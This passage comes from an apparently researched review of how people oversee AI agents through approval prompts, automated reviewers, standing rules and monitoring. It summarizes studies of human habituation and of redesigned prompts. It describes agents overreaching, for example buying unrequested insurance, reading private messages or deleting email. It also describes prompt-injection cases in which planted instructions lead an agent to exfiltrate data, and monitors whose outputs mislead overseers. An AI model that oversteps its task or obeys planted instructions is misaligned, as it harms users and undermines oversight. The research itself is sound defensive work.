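The experiment with paid testers did not closely examine this kind of judgment. A dangerous command unrelated to the task is easier to reject than one that goes slightly further than the user wanted. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) found a much higher miss rate than Anthropic's on deliberately ambiguous requests. They say their result does not contradict Anthropic's figure because the workload was different.

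It can also be hard to tell how much protection the reviewer adds to the agent's own caution. Anthropic commissioned the testing company Trajectory Labs to try 72 scenarios in which an attacker plants instructions in material the agent reads. Across ten attempts at each, no attack succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average against Anthropic's latest models in the mode that skips permission checks. The models resisted nearly all of the attacks on their own, so the test gives little evidence of how many the reviewer would have stopped.

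The software developer Simon Willison responded to the August announcement by pointing out that auto mode would still have let through 11% of the testers' dangerous commands. He agreed that confirmation fatigue is real and that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he wanted more independent confirmation of the results on planted instructions, and said he would put more effort into running agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

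The 11% matters more if auto mode leads people to use agents for longer and riskier work, because the agents then attempt more dangerous commands. At the rates in the experiment, an agent in auto mode would have to attempt nearly eight times as many dangerous commands as one with manual approval before the same number got through. Someone who keeps using the agent in the same way is unlikely to see that large an increase, but a company that moves from a few supervised sessions a day to hundreds that run overnight might.

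Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production systems. The 13.6% human catch rate it reported may not reflect how well people review such changes, because the testers were answering a stream of routine prompts about a project that wasn't theirs. Developers can avoid that stream by following Anthropic's documentation to write a rule that makes Claude Code ask before particular commands, such as publishing code, while auto mode handles the rest. They would then see only a few prompts, each about an action they had already identified as risky. Developers should become habituated more slowly under those conditions, although the experiment did not test this.

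## How developers handle agents' requests over time

Anthropic's paid testers worked through a single session on a project that wasn't theirs. Evidence about developers' own work over longer periods comes from surveys, code-review records and counts of how often people interrupt their agents. Nobody planted harmful actions in that work, so researchers can't use it to calculate what share of harmful actions developers catch. A browser game allows that calculation, but its players expected threats.

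### Careful with code, less careful with actions

For *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026. They asked separately about checking the code an agent writes and checking the actions it asks to take. Checking only the code can miss harmful actions, because a command may delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the finished code.

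In the survey, 64% of developers said they often approved at least one of seven listed types of action without close review. For individual types, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of their agent's code, 61% (64 of 105) often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% (65 of 97) of the others. That difference could easily be due to chance.

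Developers who inspected diffs, which show changes line by line, less often approved four of the seven types, including destructive commands, without careful review. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check.

The threshold of "at least one of seven" is easy to meet. The 64% includes any developer who studies every deletion but approves web requests at a glance, which may be a good use of their time. The survey also had no question about standing rules, which change the mix of prompts a developer sees, so developers who gave the same answer can behave very differently.

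Developers who knew about the dangers tended to review less closely. Among those aware of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% (103 of 147) often approved something without close review, compared with 43% (20 of 46) of those who knew of none. The odds were still 2.8 times as high for the first group (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 5.8) after adjusting for how often and how long people had used agents and how the researchers had recruited them. Developers working on systems whose failure could physically hurt someone also reported approving more without close review, for six of the seven types.

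This association probably doesn't mean that hearing about incidents makes people careless. The survey took place only once, so it can't show which came first, and careless approval may have caused some of the incidents that people knew about. Developers under heavy pressure may both see more go wrong and have less time to read prompts, and the analysis did not adjust for workload or type of task. Some people also tend to tick more boxes or agree more readily on any survey, which could contribute to the association. Still, the result weakens the hope that people will read prompts properly once they know the risks.

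### What practitioners say about reading requests

*Let the Agent Do It?* surveyed 107 practitioners about permissions. Their answers about their own carefulness depended on the question. While 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions, only 47.7% said they read the requests carefully. In addition, 33.6% said they skimmed the requests, and 20.6% said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, which may be an underestimate, since few people like to admit it.

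Developers are somewhat sensible about which requests they check closely. About three-quarters of those surveyed said they checked requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully, and 63.6% said they looked harder at requests they didn't expect. But in the 18 interviews that preceded the survey, practitioners described how familiarity and deadlines made them less careful. One had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after enough similar requests. Another described having three hours to deliver something and reading none of what the agent produced.

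Approving the same request many times is therefore poor evidence that someone wants it approved. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns designers about this because some proposed systems learn a user's preferences from past decisions. If the user was tired or rushed and approved requests without considering them, the system would turn those approvals into a standing rule.

### Reviews of agent-written code over seven months

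Records of people's behavior avoid the problem of self-report. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied reviews of pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared software project. A reviewer can approve the change, ask for revisions or just comment. Reviewing a pull request is easier than answering a permission prompt, because the reviewer can see the finished change and no agent is waiting.

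The data cover 11,429 reviews of agent-written changes on GitHub between January and July 2025, by 400 people who each reviewed at least ten. The researchers put each person's reviews in order and divided them into ten levels of experience:

| | Earliest tenth | Latest tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Revisions requested | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on particular lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
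| Words in those comments, per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

Between the two extremes compared in the table, approval rose by 14.5 percentage points and the number of comments fell by 22%. Approval rose less between the first and second halves of each reviewer's record, from 30.1% to 36.8%. While 52% of reviewers became more approving, 28% became less so.

The median time between the opening of a pull request and its review also rose, from 3.9 hours in the first half to 13.5 hours in the second. Yu and colleagues think the pull requests spent most of that time waiting in a queue, which would fit a growing workload, but their records don't show when reviewers were reading.

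### Habituation or justified trust

Reviewers may have stopped looking closely, or they may have noticed that the agents were getting better. The companies that make the main agents in the data all updated them during 2025. Yu and colleagues lean towards the first explanation, habituation, but each piece of their evidence could also be explained by better agents.

The researchers found that approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, while approval of agents' changes rose. Reviewers were therefore unlikely to have become more lenient about everything. But the two approval rates would also have diverged if only the agents' work had improved.

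Approval also correlated more strongly with a reviewer's experience than with the date. Better agents should have raised approval among new and experienced reviewers alike, so this is the best argument that the reviewers changed. But each reviewer gains experience as time passes, so seven months of data can't separate the two well. Reviewers may also have learned which tasks to give an agent, which would raise approval with experience even if they reviewed just as carefully.

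The third argument is that comments fell most among the reviewers whose approval rose most. According to the paper, reviewers who had only come to trust agents more would have kept inspecting as thoroughly. But a comment usually points out something to fix, so the number of comments depends on how many faults there are as well as how hard reviewers look for them.

Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, studied the same reviewers again in September 2026 to see whether their language had changed. Approval again rose, from 30.5% to 36.6% with each reviewer weighted equally. But across 10,104 comments, they found no decline in word variety, amount of information, references to specific code or the share of comments that called for action. The average comment had 17.6 words at the start and 17.5 at the end, so the earlier fall in words per review came from fewer comments, not shorter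 ones.

When reviewers commented, they did so as fully as before, which counts against a general decline in effort. It doesn't rule out habituation, because someone who approves a change without reading it leaves no comment to analyze. Individual reviewers' styles did change, each in a different way. Changes in approval also tended to come before changes in how technical the comments were, so a company that watched comments for early signs of fatigue would probably notice too late.

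Neither paper measured the quality of the approved code, which would show whether developers were right to approve more. If a growing share of approved changes later proved faulty, developers were probably checking them less carefully, whereas a flat or falling share would mean that approving more was reasonable.

### A game in which a third of the commands were threats

For *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026), the developer Alex Wauters analyzed a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands against the clock. It recorded 409,000 decisions in more than 40,000 plays. On average, players missed about a third of the threats, but their errors varied greatly from one command to another:

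| Command | Correct answer | Players who got it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious destruction, such as deleting every file | Deny | 11.7% |
| Lasting changes, such as a hidden scheduled task | Deny | 23.8% |
| Sending data out or running untrusted code | Deny | 33.4% |
| Reading files outside the task, such as cloud passwords | Deny | 35.0% |
| "npm run analyze" | Deny | 64.7% |
| Stopping a program that occupies a network port | Approve | 43% |
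| Deleting old build files | Approve | 45% |
| Switching to an internal source of software packages | Approve | 59% |

The command "npm run analyze" runs whatever script the project has stored under the name "analyze". In the game, that script sent data to an outside server. Players could see this in the agent's log just above the prompt, yet nearly two-thirds approved. Players missed three commands of this kind 52.5% of the time, compared with 28.4% for other attempts to send data out or run untrusted code. Many players apparently judged the command by its familiar name, which supports stating the effect in the prompt itself, as some redesigned prompts described below do.

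Players also refused harmless commands, which shows that they weren't simply inattentive. Deleting build files, for example, is routine, but the command resembles one that wipes a disk. Wauters lists these commands because players refused them so often, so their refusal rates don't represent safe commands overall. Although 35.2% of players caught every threat, only 20.8% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands.

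The players caught about two-thirds of the threats, whereas Anthropic's testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands. Expectation probably explains much of the gap. About 34% of the commands in the game were threats, and players knew they were supposed to spot them, while the testers didn't know to look for a dangerous command. As in the visual search experiments, common targets should lead to more correct detections and more false alarms, and the players made many of both.

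Users would not stay that suspicious in ordinary work. Suppose again that 2 of every 1,000 prompts are for harmful actions. A user who refused a fifth of the harmless ones would turn down about 200 of them and block at most two harmful actions. That user would soon relax or switch the prompts off.

The game differed from work on a real project in other ways too. Players made about ten decisions per play on average, which left little time for habituation, and a wrong refusal lost them points instead of holding up a project. However, the clock probably made them miss threats they would have caught with more time. Their miss rate rose towards the end of a play, but they were also rushing to fit in more commands. The players and the testers also saw different sets of commands, so the gap between them doesn't measure the effect of expectation alone.

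### Experienced users approve automatically and interrupt more

Developers can also let an agent run without approving each action and stop it when something looks wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how Claude Code users divided their effort between these two approaches before auto mode existed. People with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% among those with 750. Interruptions also increased with experience, from 5% of turns (stretches of the agent's work) among users with around ten sessions to about 9% among experienced users.

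Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users check each action beforehand, so they seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when necessary. The company concludes that rules requiring people to approve every action would add friction without necessarily making agents safer.

The rise in interruptions is some evidence that experienced users still pay attention, but it has other possible causes. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more correction. The study covered people who had signed up within the previous five months, and anyone who reached 750 sessions in that time was an unusually heavy user who may have worked differently from the start. Some interruptions may also replace refusals, because someone who approves everything automatically gets no prompt to refuse and can object only by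 stopping the agent.

Independent data show a flatter pattern. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. Users interrupted 4.5% of Claude Code's turns, and the rate stayed steady over time, even as the share of sessions in which an agent wrote virtually all the code grew from under 20% to over 50% in eight months. The study didn't track individuals as they gained experience, so it doesn't directly contradict Anthropic's result.

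Anthropic found that Claude Code paused for clarification more often than people interrupted it. But in the open-source sessions, it asked in only about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted.

### Monitoring as an alternative to approving each step

An interruption prevents harm only if the person is watching, recognizes the problem and stops the agent in time. *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a 2026 framework for human oversight, points out that monitoring gets worse when the relevant cues are hidden, delayed or scattered across systems. All three problems are common with agents.

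Many developers don't watch their agents closely. In the North Carolina State survey, 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed, while 40.2% of the practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* said they let it run with little active monitoring. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in mid-2025 and found that they rarely monitored agents in real time. Instead, they glanced at the log or became suspicious when a run took unusually long. Most of these developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and they tended to give agents small tasks that finished quickly, so they had less need to watch than someone running an agent overnight.

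People who do look can miss problems that aren't obvious. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced a defect. Participants readily noticed the defect when the code failed its checks, but when the code passed, they often missed it and remained highly confident. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people who read an agent's step-by-step record also missed small errors with large effects. A new display helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but no more accurate.

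Developers usually interrupt agents for reasons other than preventing harm. Anthropic reports that they most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical details or corrections (32%) or because it was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Wu and colleagues similarly found that developers intervened more often because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%) than because it was about to run a risky or destructive command (34%). Monitoring helps people steer agents, but no study has measured what share of harmful actions it catches.

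Timing is the most basic limit on a developer's ability to stop an agent. In Anthropic's data, half of Claude Code's turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, and a command can delete a folder in a moment. Summer Yue noticed her agent deleting her email but couldn't stop it from her phone. Some of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed couldn't reliably redirect an agent midway, and one of them usually had to stop it and start again. In the open-source sessions, users pushed back after about 46% of prompts, but by then the agent had finished its turn.

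Monitoring is therefore best suited to actions that people can undo, provided they can later find out what happened. Only 20% of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed logged or audited their agents' actions. Developers who gave their agents more freedom didn't tend to use more safeguards, but they often approved more actions without close review.

Actions that can't be undone still need a check beforehand, but they seem to be rare. Anthropic had a model classify nearly a million actions by agents that its customers had built, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If agents asked only about those, people would see about one prompt for every 125 actions. The agent's software would first have to recognize them, and a familiar command such as "npm run analyze" can hide one.

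## Everyday users supervising an AI assistant

Developers can often read the commands they approve, but AI assistants also book rides, send messages and look through bank records for people who have never written code. The prompts these people see are about ordinary things, so lack of expertise should matter less. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested how well such users stop overreach when they approve every action, when a model screens the actions first, and when they set rules in advance.

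### One simulated day, three arrangements

In August 2026 Yan recruited US residents through the research platform UserTesting, leaving out anyone in the software industry. After exclusions planned in advance, 113 people remained. They supervised an assistant through a scripted day in which it sorted out an inbox and calendar, got them to the airport and finished their trip plans. The assistant took or proposed 18 actions. The tasks required 11 of them, and the other seven were overreach, such as buying travel insurance nobody had requested.

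Everyone saw the same plain-language description of each action, but the groups had different ways of controlling the assistant:

- **Approve everything** (34 people). Participants allowed or denied all 18 actions.
- **Automated reviewer first** (44 people). A model had judged beforehand whether each action fitted the task. Eight actions ran automatically, and participants decided on the other ten, which included all seven cases of overreach.
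- **Standing rules first** (35 people). Before the day began, participants chose "Do it automatically", "Ask me first" or "Never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five harmless actions, such as searching the inbox, fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

The reviewer could only allow an action or pass it to the participant. Unlike Claude Code's auto mode, it couldn't block anything, so the experiment doesn't show how well a reviewer with that power would protect everyday users.

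| | Approve everything | Automated reviewer first | Standing rules first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Required actions completed | 94.1% | 96.9% | At most 97.1% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

At most 97.1% of the required actions went through, because "Never" rules blocked 11 of the 385 and participants may have denied a few more. Yan describes completion as high in all three groups, so the groups differed mainly in how much overreach they allowed.

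After adjustment for the action and the order of events, people with standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who approved everything (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than people with the reviewer, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

Standing rules cut the number of prompts by 39% but saved little time. Setting the rules took about half a minute, and the total time was only 13 seconds shorter than for people who approved everything, a difference that could be due to chance. Yan expects the saving to grow over longer use, since people set the rules once and avoid prompts every day.

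People who were asked to approve every action did much better than Anthropic's testers, catching 59.6% of overreach. As with the players of the browser game, this may be partly because unwanted actions were so common, at 39% of their prompts. Few people would keep an assistant that overstepped that often, so 59.6% probably overstates what they would catch in everyday use.

### Why people with standing rules let more through

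The 35 participants with standing rules set 140 rules between them. They chose "Ask me first" for 114, "Never" for 16 and "Do it automatically" for 10, so only 26 rules settled anything in advance. The assistant attempted 245 overreach actions in this group:

- "Never" rules blocked 31.
- "Do it automatically" rules let 15 run.
- "Ask me first" rules sent 199 to the participants, who approved 133 and denied 66.

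Participants had personally approved 133 (90%) of the 148 overreach actions that ran. In most cases the rule worked as written and the participant then approved the action, while few actions ran without being seen because a rule was careless.

Participants with standing rules approved 66.8% of the overreach they were asked about, compared with 46.1% for those with the reviewer and 40.3% for those asked to approve every action. If participants with standing rules had approved each action as often as the last group did, they would have blocked about 61% of the overreach, slightly more than the last group blocked.

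Yan warns that these approval rates aren't directly comparable. Someone who firmly objected to an assistant reading their messages could choose "Never", and the approval rate would then not include their objection. But this can't explain the whole gap. Even if participants had denied every overreach action that their rules settled for them, they would have approved 133 of 245, or 54%.

Seeing fewer prompts doesn't explain the gap either, because people with the reviewer saw slightly fewer than people who set rules, yet approved much less. Perhaps setting rules made people feel already protected, so they questioned each request less, but the experiment didn't test this.

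"Ask me first" was a sensible choice for most categories. A "Never" rule on spending would have blocked the airport ride the user had requested, while under an automatic rule the assistant would also have bought the insurance and a lounge pass. A spending limit of the kind gamblers set in advance would not have helped, because the unwanted extras, at $12 and $25, cost less than the $35 ride.

None of the day's tasks required private information, so a "Never" rule would have blocked the assistant's attempts to read it without interfering with the tasks. Only 10 of the 35 participants chose that rule, while 23 chose to be asked. The assistant read bank transactions or private messages in 36 of 70 attempts. Choosing to be asked was still reasonable, because participants could not have known beforehand that they would never need to say yes.

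Yan recommends narrower rules, such as one that allows messages to a particular person but still asks about new recipients. Software would also have to recognize which rule applies. Yan built a language-model classifier to do this and tested it separately on 120 software tools. In simulations of "Never" rules, it failed to stop 14% of the tools that a rule should have blocked. Participants didn't encounter these errors because Yan had set the category of every action beforehand. The same rules could therefore let more actions through in a real product.

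### A phone call and a public post

Approval varied greatly from one kind of overreach to another. The table shows how often participants said yes when asked.

| Overreach action | Approve everything | Automated reviewer first | Standing rules first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
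| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Post publicly that the user is traveling | 21% | 30% | 48% |

Among people who approved everything, the call to the airport passed more than four times as often as the public post. The user had requested neither action, and both send information to someone else. But the call looks like help with the trip, while the post tells strangers that the user is away from home. Participants seem to have judged whether an action would be useful or risky more than whether it belonged to the task. A careful person can judge this well if the description reveals the risk, but would probably approve an unrequested action that looks helpful and has a hidden downside.

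Even without the airport call, people who had to approve every action blocked more of the overreach (68%) than people with standing rules (about 45%).

### Harm or welcome favor?

Yan counted an action as overreach if the day's tasks did not call for it, whether or not the participant wanted it. But someone who approves $12 of travel insurance may be glad the assistant suggested it. One could argue that the approval authorizes the purchase, and that a system that lets people accept useful suggestions is working as intended. Yan accepts that these approvals broke no rule, since "Ask me first" leaves the decision to the user.

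The participants' earlier answers suggest that some of the actions they approved were unwelcome. Before the simulated day, everyone said how an assistant should handle eight examples, such as reading private messages without being asked. In the group with standing rules, 56 of the overreach prompts concerned something the participant had said the assistant should never do. Participants approved 24 of these, and 17 of the 35 people did so at least once.

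They may have reconsidered once they saw the details, or they may have agreed to something they didn't want, and Yan can't tell which. The 39.6% is therefore best read as the share of unrequested actions that the arrangement stopped, not the share of harm it prevented.

Yan predicted that outcomes would match people's earlier preferences more often under standing rules than under the reviewer, but they did not. About 74% of outcomes matched under the reviewer, and the estimated rate under standing rules was 3 points lower, a difference that could be due to chance.

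### How much weight the experiment can bear

Nobody's money or messages were at risk. Participants lost nothing by approving a bad purchase or refusing a useful one, so the low stakes could have pushed their decisions in either direction. The four categories were coarse, and people might have chosen "Ask me first" less often if they could have written more specific rules. The experiment covered one short session, which was too little time to show whether people would improve their rules or tire of the prompts.

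Recruitment is another weakness. After the first round, Yan recruited more people for the standing-rules group alone, so 19 of its 35 members were not randomly assigned. Among the 94 people from the first round, those with standing rules blocked 25.0 points less overreach than those who approved everything. That gap is even larger than in the full sample, so the late recruits did not create the result.

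But in the first round, only 16 people ended up in the group with standing rules, compared with 34 and 44 in the other groups. If people were equally likely to be assigned to each group, chance would rarely produce one so small. More people may have quit the version with rules before finishing, and those who stayed may have been unusually patient or agreeable.

### Feeling in control

After the simulated day, participants rated how much they felt in control. Ratings were high in all three groups and did not reliably differ, even though people with standing rules had let through about 1.4 more overreach actions each than people who were asked to approve every action. The groups also gave similar ratings for effort, uncertainty, understanding and willingness to use the interface. A company relying only on such ratings would have had no reason to prefer one arrangement over another.

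Confidence was just as poor a guide in the programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues. Participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where they missed a hidden defect. Halfway through, the researchers showed them how their first solutions had done, but their average confidence on tasks with hidden defects fell only from 4.17 to 4.09.

Asking people how thoroughly they had checked was more informative. Their average answer was 4.14 when they caught the defect and 3.49 when they missed it. They also spent 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they caught it and 5.8 minutes on the others.

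People seemed to check more carefully after an obvious failure, but only briefly. They caught 12 of 24 hidden defects in the task right after one with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The numbers are small and the tasks varied in difficulty, so this is only suggestive. These participants could program, but the 12 regular AI users the researchers interviewed described similar lapses. Some did not realize they had stopped checking until something went wrong. For example, one discovered that an article the AI had cited did not exist.

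### Overseeing an agent on manipulative websites

Users may also have to protect an agent from the websites it visits. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, built 16 websites that each contained one dark pattern, a design that manipulates people into choices they wouldn't otherwise make. One site, for example, preselected a data-sharing option. Twenty-two people completed eight tasks themselves and oversaw OpenAI's Operator on the other eight by watching recordings of it. They let the recording play to show approval and skipped it to object.

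Across the 16 designs, people avoided the manipulation an average of 72% of the time when acting alone and 85% when overseeing Operator. Tang and colleagues report that oversight helped in 14 of the 16 tasks, but their results show an improvement in ten, a decline in two, and no change in four, where everyone avoided the manipulation in both conditions. Only about 11 people faced each design in each condition, so one person could change a rate by about nine percentage points.

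Much of the credit may belong to the agent. In an earlier test without a person overseeing it, Operator avoided 11 of the 16 manipulations and stopped to ask for confirmation on the other five. Those five, where the outcome depended on the person, were also the ones that overseers handled worst:

| Manipulation | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when overseeing Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Confusingly worded option | 46% | 82% |
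| Unwanted setting selected in advance | 33% | 80% |
| Forced communication or disclosure | 25% | 50% |
| Important information disguised as irrelevant | 20% | 33% |
| Optional registration that looks compulsory | 40% | 25% |

People still did better on four of these five designs than they had alone. Tang and colleagues attribute this to caution, because overseers often stopped the agent when it did something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions. That protected them even when they hadn't spotted the manipulation. But stopping carried no penalty in the study, and the avoidance rate doesn't measure how often they would have interrupted an agent that was working properly.

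Overseers also saw less of each website. They reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of cases, compared with 59% when they worked alone, because many looked only at what the agent had selected. "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones," one participant said. Thirteen of the 22 had to guess why the agent had made a choice.

Participants almost always examined an action when Operator explicitly asked them to confirm it, as it did before placing an order. But a person can examine the order on the screen and still not know whether the agent read the small print or compared other products. Some participants accepted the unnecessary registration because they were used to websites that require an account.

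### Predicting what a user would allow

If people answer prompts inconsistently and avoid settling questions in advance, software could try to learn their preferences and answer for them. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025; not the team that surveyed developers) tested this for requests to share personal data. They asked 203 US adults to imagine training a future assistant and to say, for example, whether it could give a travel service their passport details. Participants could answer "always" or "never", or say yes or no for now and be asked again next time.

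On average, participants answered "always" to 34% of requests and "never" to 11%. They left the next decision open in the remaining 55%. Yan's participants similarly preferred to be asked. Participants also shared more than the tasks required. When they mistakenly thought a task needed a piece of requested data, they agreed to share it about 78% of the time.

Wu and colleagues then built a predictor from a language model and a program that finds people with similar preferences. The language model used each person's earlier decisions and details such as age and trust in AI. The predictor was right 85.1% of the time. It would have wrongly granted 15.2% of the requests that users had refused and wrongly refused 14.8% of those they had allowed. About one in 14 of the items it would have shared was something the user had said never to share.

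Because 69% of the answers in the test were "always", a program that shared everything would have been right 69% of the time, which makes an accuracy of 85.1% less impressive. Without data on a person's earlier decisions, the predictor scored slightly lower than that program, at 66.9%, but it would have wrongly granted 31% of the refused requests, while the program would have granted all of them. With data on one to four of the person's earlier tasks, the predictor's accuracy rose to 77.7%.

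The test was also easier than real use. It included only "always" and "never" answers, so it left out cases where people wanted to decide later. The paper apparently also excluded requests for unnecessary data from this part of the analysis. If so, the error rates don't show how the predictor would handle an agent that asks for more than it needs.

Some people are much easier to predict than others. The predictor was right every time for 12.7% of users, but only 49% of the time for one person who shared freely when traveling and refused requests about shopping and money. *PrivacySIM* (2026), which uses the same data to test whether language models can imitate people's privacy decisions, reports that few requests received the same answer from nearly everyone, and that the same person might share their location with one app but not another.

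In *Structure-Aware Transformers for Hierarchical Authorization in Personal AI Agents*, Cui, Ding and Bi (2026) address a different kind of error, in which the predictions contradict each other. For example, an assistant can't place an order without access to a credit card, so predicting that the user would allow the order but not the card is contradictory. Their model rules out these contradictions by making each permission depend on the ones it requires. Predictions that are consistent with each other can still be wrong about what the user wants. The researchers envision asking users to approve a batch of predicted permissions at once, which would replace many small prompts with one larger one.

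Wu and colleagues raised their predictor's accuracy to 94.4% by letting it answer only when it was confident, but it then answered only 25.9% of the requests. The user would have to decide the rest, which would presumably include most of the difficult ones.

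## Redesigned approval prompts for AI agents

Most people in the experiments described so far saw a prompt that named the agent's next action and little else. Researchers have since tested prompts that explain more, appear at calculated moments or require a written answer. These designs are meant to change what people know or must do before they approve something, whereas changing a warning's appearance only slows the loss of attention.

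### Stating what an action would do

Suppose a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor "summary totals only". The agent reads a vendor's note in which an attacker has hidden instructions, and it copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks for approval to send the file to the auditor. The user has approved this recipient, the agent is allowed to send files, and the file's name looks ordinary. A user could read the whole prompt and still approve sending the raw rows, which they had told the agent not to share.

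In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) use the term "cumulative authorization failure" for cases where an action that is acceptable by itself completes something the user ruled out. They compared four prompts for such cases. The conventional prompt gave a short description of the action. A more precise version added the exact tool, file and recipient. The next added the user's original instruction and a chronological log of all the agent's actions.

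The last prompt contained the same facts as the log but arranged them to show the action's consequence. It quoted the user's restriction at the top and, just above the buttons, showed that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that the agent was about to send it to the auditor. Reviewers could open the log entries supporting this statement. The prompt didn't indicate whether the action broke the user's rule, so reviewers had to decide for themselves.

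To write such a statement, software has to track where a file came from. The researchers' monitor attaches to each new file the history of every file the agent read to make it, even if the agent copied nothing sensitive. The monitor uses a record of the agent's actual commands rather than the agent's own description, because an agent that has followed an attacker's instructions might mislabel the file as a summary.

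The researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each prompt. Each volunteer made 12 decisions (960 in total), half of them about harmful requests.

| Prompt | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Comprehension score | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 seconds |
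| Full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 seconds |
| Stated consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 seconds |

People approved 31 percentage points fewer harmful requests when the prompt stated the consequence than when they saw the conventional prompt, but only six points fewer harmless ones. They therefore became better at telling the two apart, not just more suspicious. The full log accounts for 22.5 of the 31 points, so most of the improvement came from giving people the information at all.

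The benefit of arranging the same facts around the consequence is less certain. After adjustment, people's approval rate for harmful requests was 7.9 percentage points lower than with the log, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher, which includes zero. They also answered about five seconds faster than with the log, and the evidence for this is slightly stronger. But they took twice as long to answer the consequence prompt as the conventional one, and they rated both detailed prompts as much more demanding.

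The statement made no difference when a violation depended on a chain of earlier steps. People approved 7 of 30 such harmful requests with each detailed prompt. Hossain and colleagues suspect that one sentence is too short to explain how a restricted fact passed through several files. These groups are small, so the result is mainly useful for deciding what to study next.

Every consequence statement in the study was correct. A real monitor will sometimes be wrong, and a confidently worded but mistaken statement above the "Approve" button could mislead people who would otherwise have checked a log. Hossain and colleagues say researchers should test this by showing people deliberately faulty statements.

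In tests without people, the monitor detected 107 of 120 violations. When it didn't compare each action with the user's own restriction, it detected only 38% of the violations that depended on earlier steps, down from 86%, and raised more false alarms. When the researchers let the monitor block actions, harmful effects fell from 52 to 6 in 120 runs with one small open model and from 58 to 7 with another. In each case, the agents completed four fewer harmless tasks out of 120.

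Blocking therefore worked better than any of the prompts, though the comparison is rough because the people and the monitor judged different cases. The monitor also had a complete record of what the agent did. Without part of that record, the monitor detected only 64% of the violations that depended on earlier steps.

### Displays that make review faster

The controlled experiment in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* gives a reason not to judge a display by how quickly people use it. Twelve employees of a large technology company checked answers that an agent had found on the web. Half of the answers were wrong. The usual display was a long record of steps and screenshots. The new display added a list of the task's requirements, with a green check mark beside each one the agent had supposedly met, and a list of the agent's assumptions.

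With the new display, people who spotted a wrong answer did so in 230 seconds on average, down from 271. But people judged only two more of the 48 answers correctly (77.1%, up from 72.9%). When they mistook a wrong answer for a right one, their average confidence rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale.

The check marks may explain this result. The researchers based them on the agent's own reasoning, so a requirement got a green mark even when the agent had wrongly judged it met. People also tended to accept a wrong answer when the process looked reasonable. The experiment had only 12 participants, so it may have been too small to detect a modest gain in accuracy. Participants could also search the web, and many redid the task themselves, which may have made the results for the two displays more similar.

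*From Review to Reuse* (2026) reports a better result for a display that presents an agent's run as a workflow. People checked for errors such as an agent mistaking a fictional place in a CV for a real European location, or a request that sent articles to the wrong destination. The odds of a successful check were about 14 times as high with the workflow, but the estimate is very imprecise, and the true ratio could be below two or above 100.

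One possible reason for the difference is that people could rerun a step of the workflow and compare its result with the final output. That gives them independent evidence, whereas a check mark only shows the agent's conclusion. An approval prompt can't always let people rerun a step, because doing so may be the action that needs approval. It can still link to information the agent didn't write, such as the original email or the list of files a command would delete.

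### Making people think before they approve

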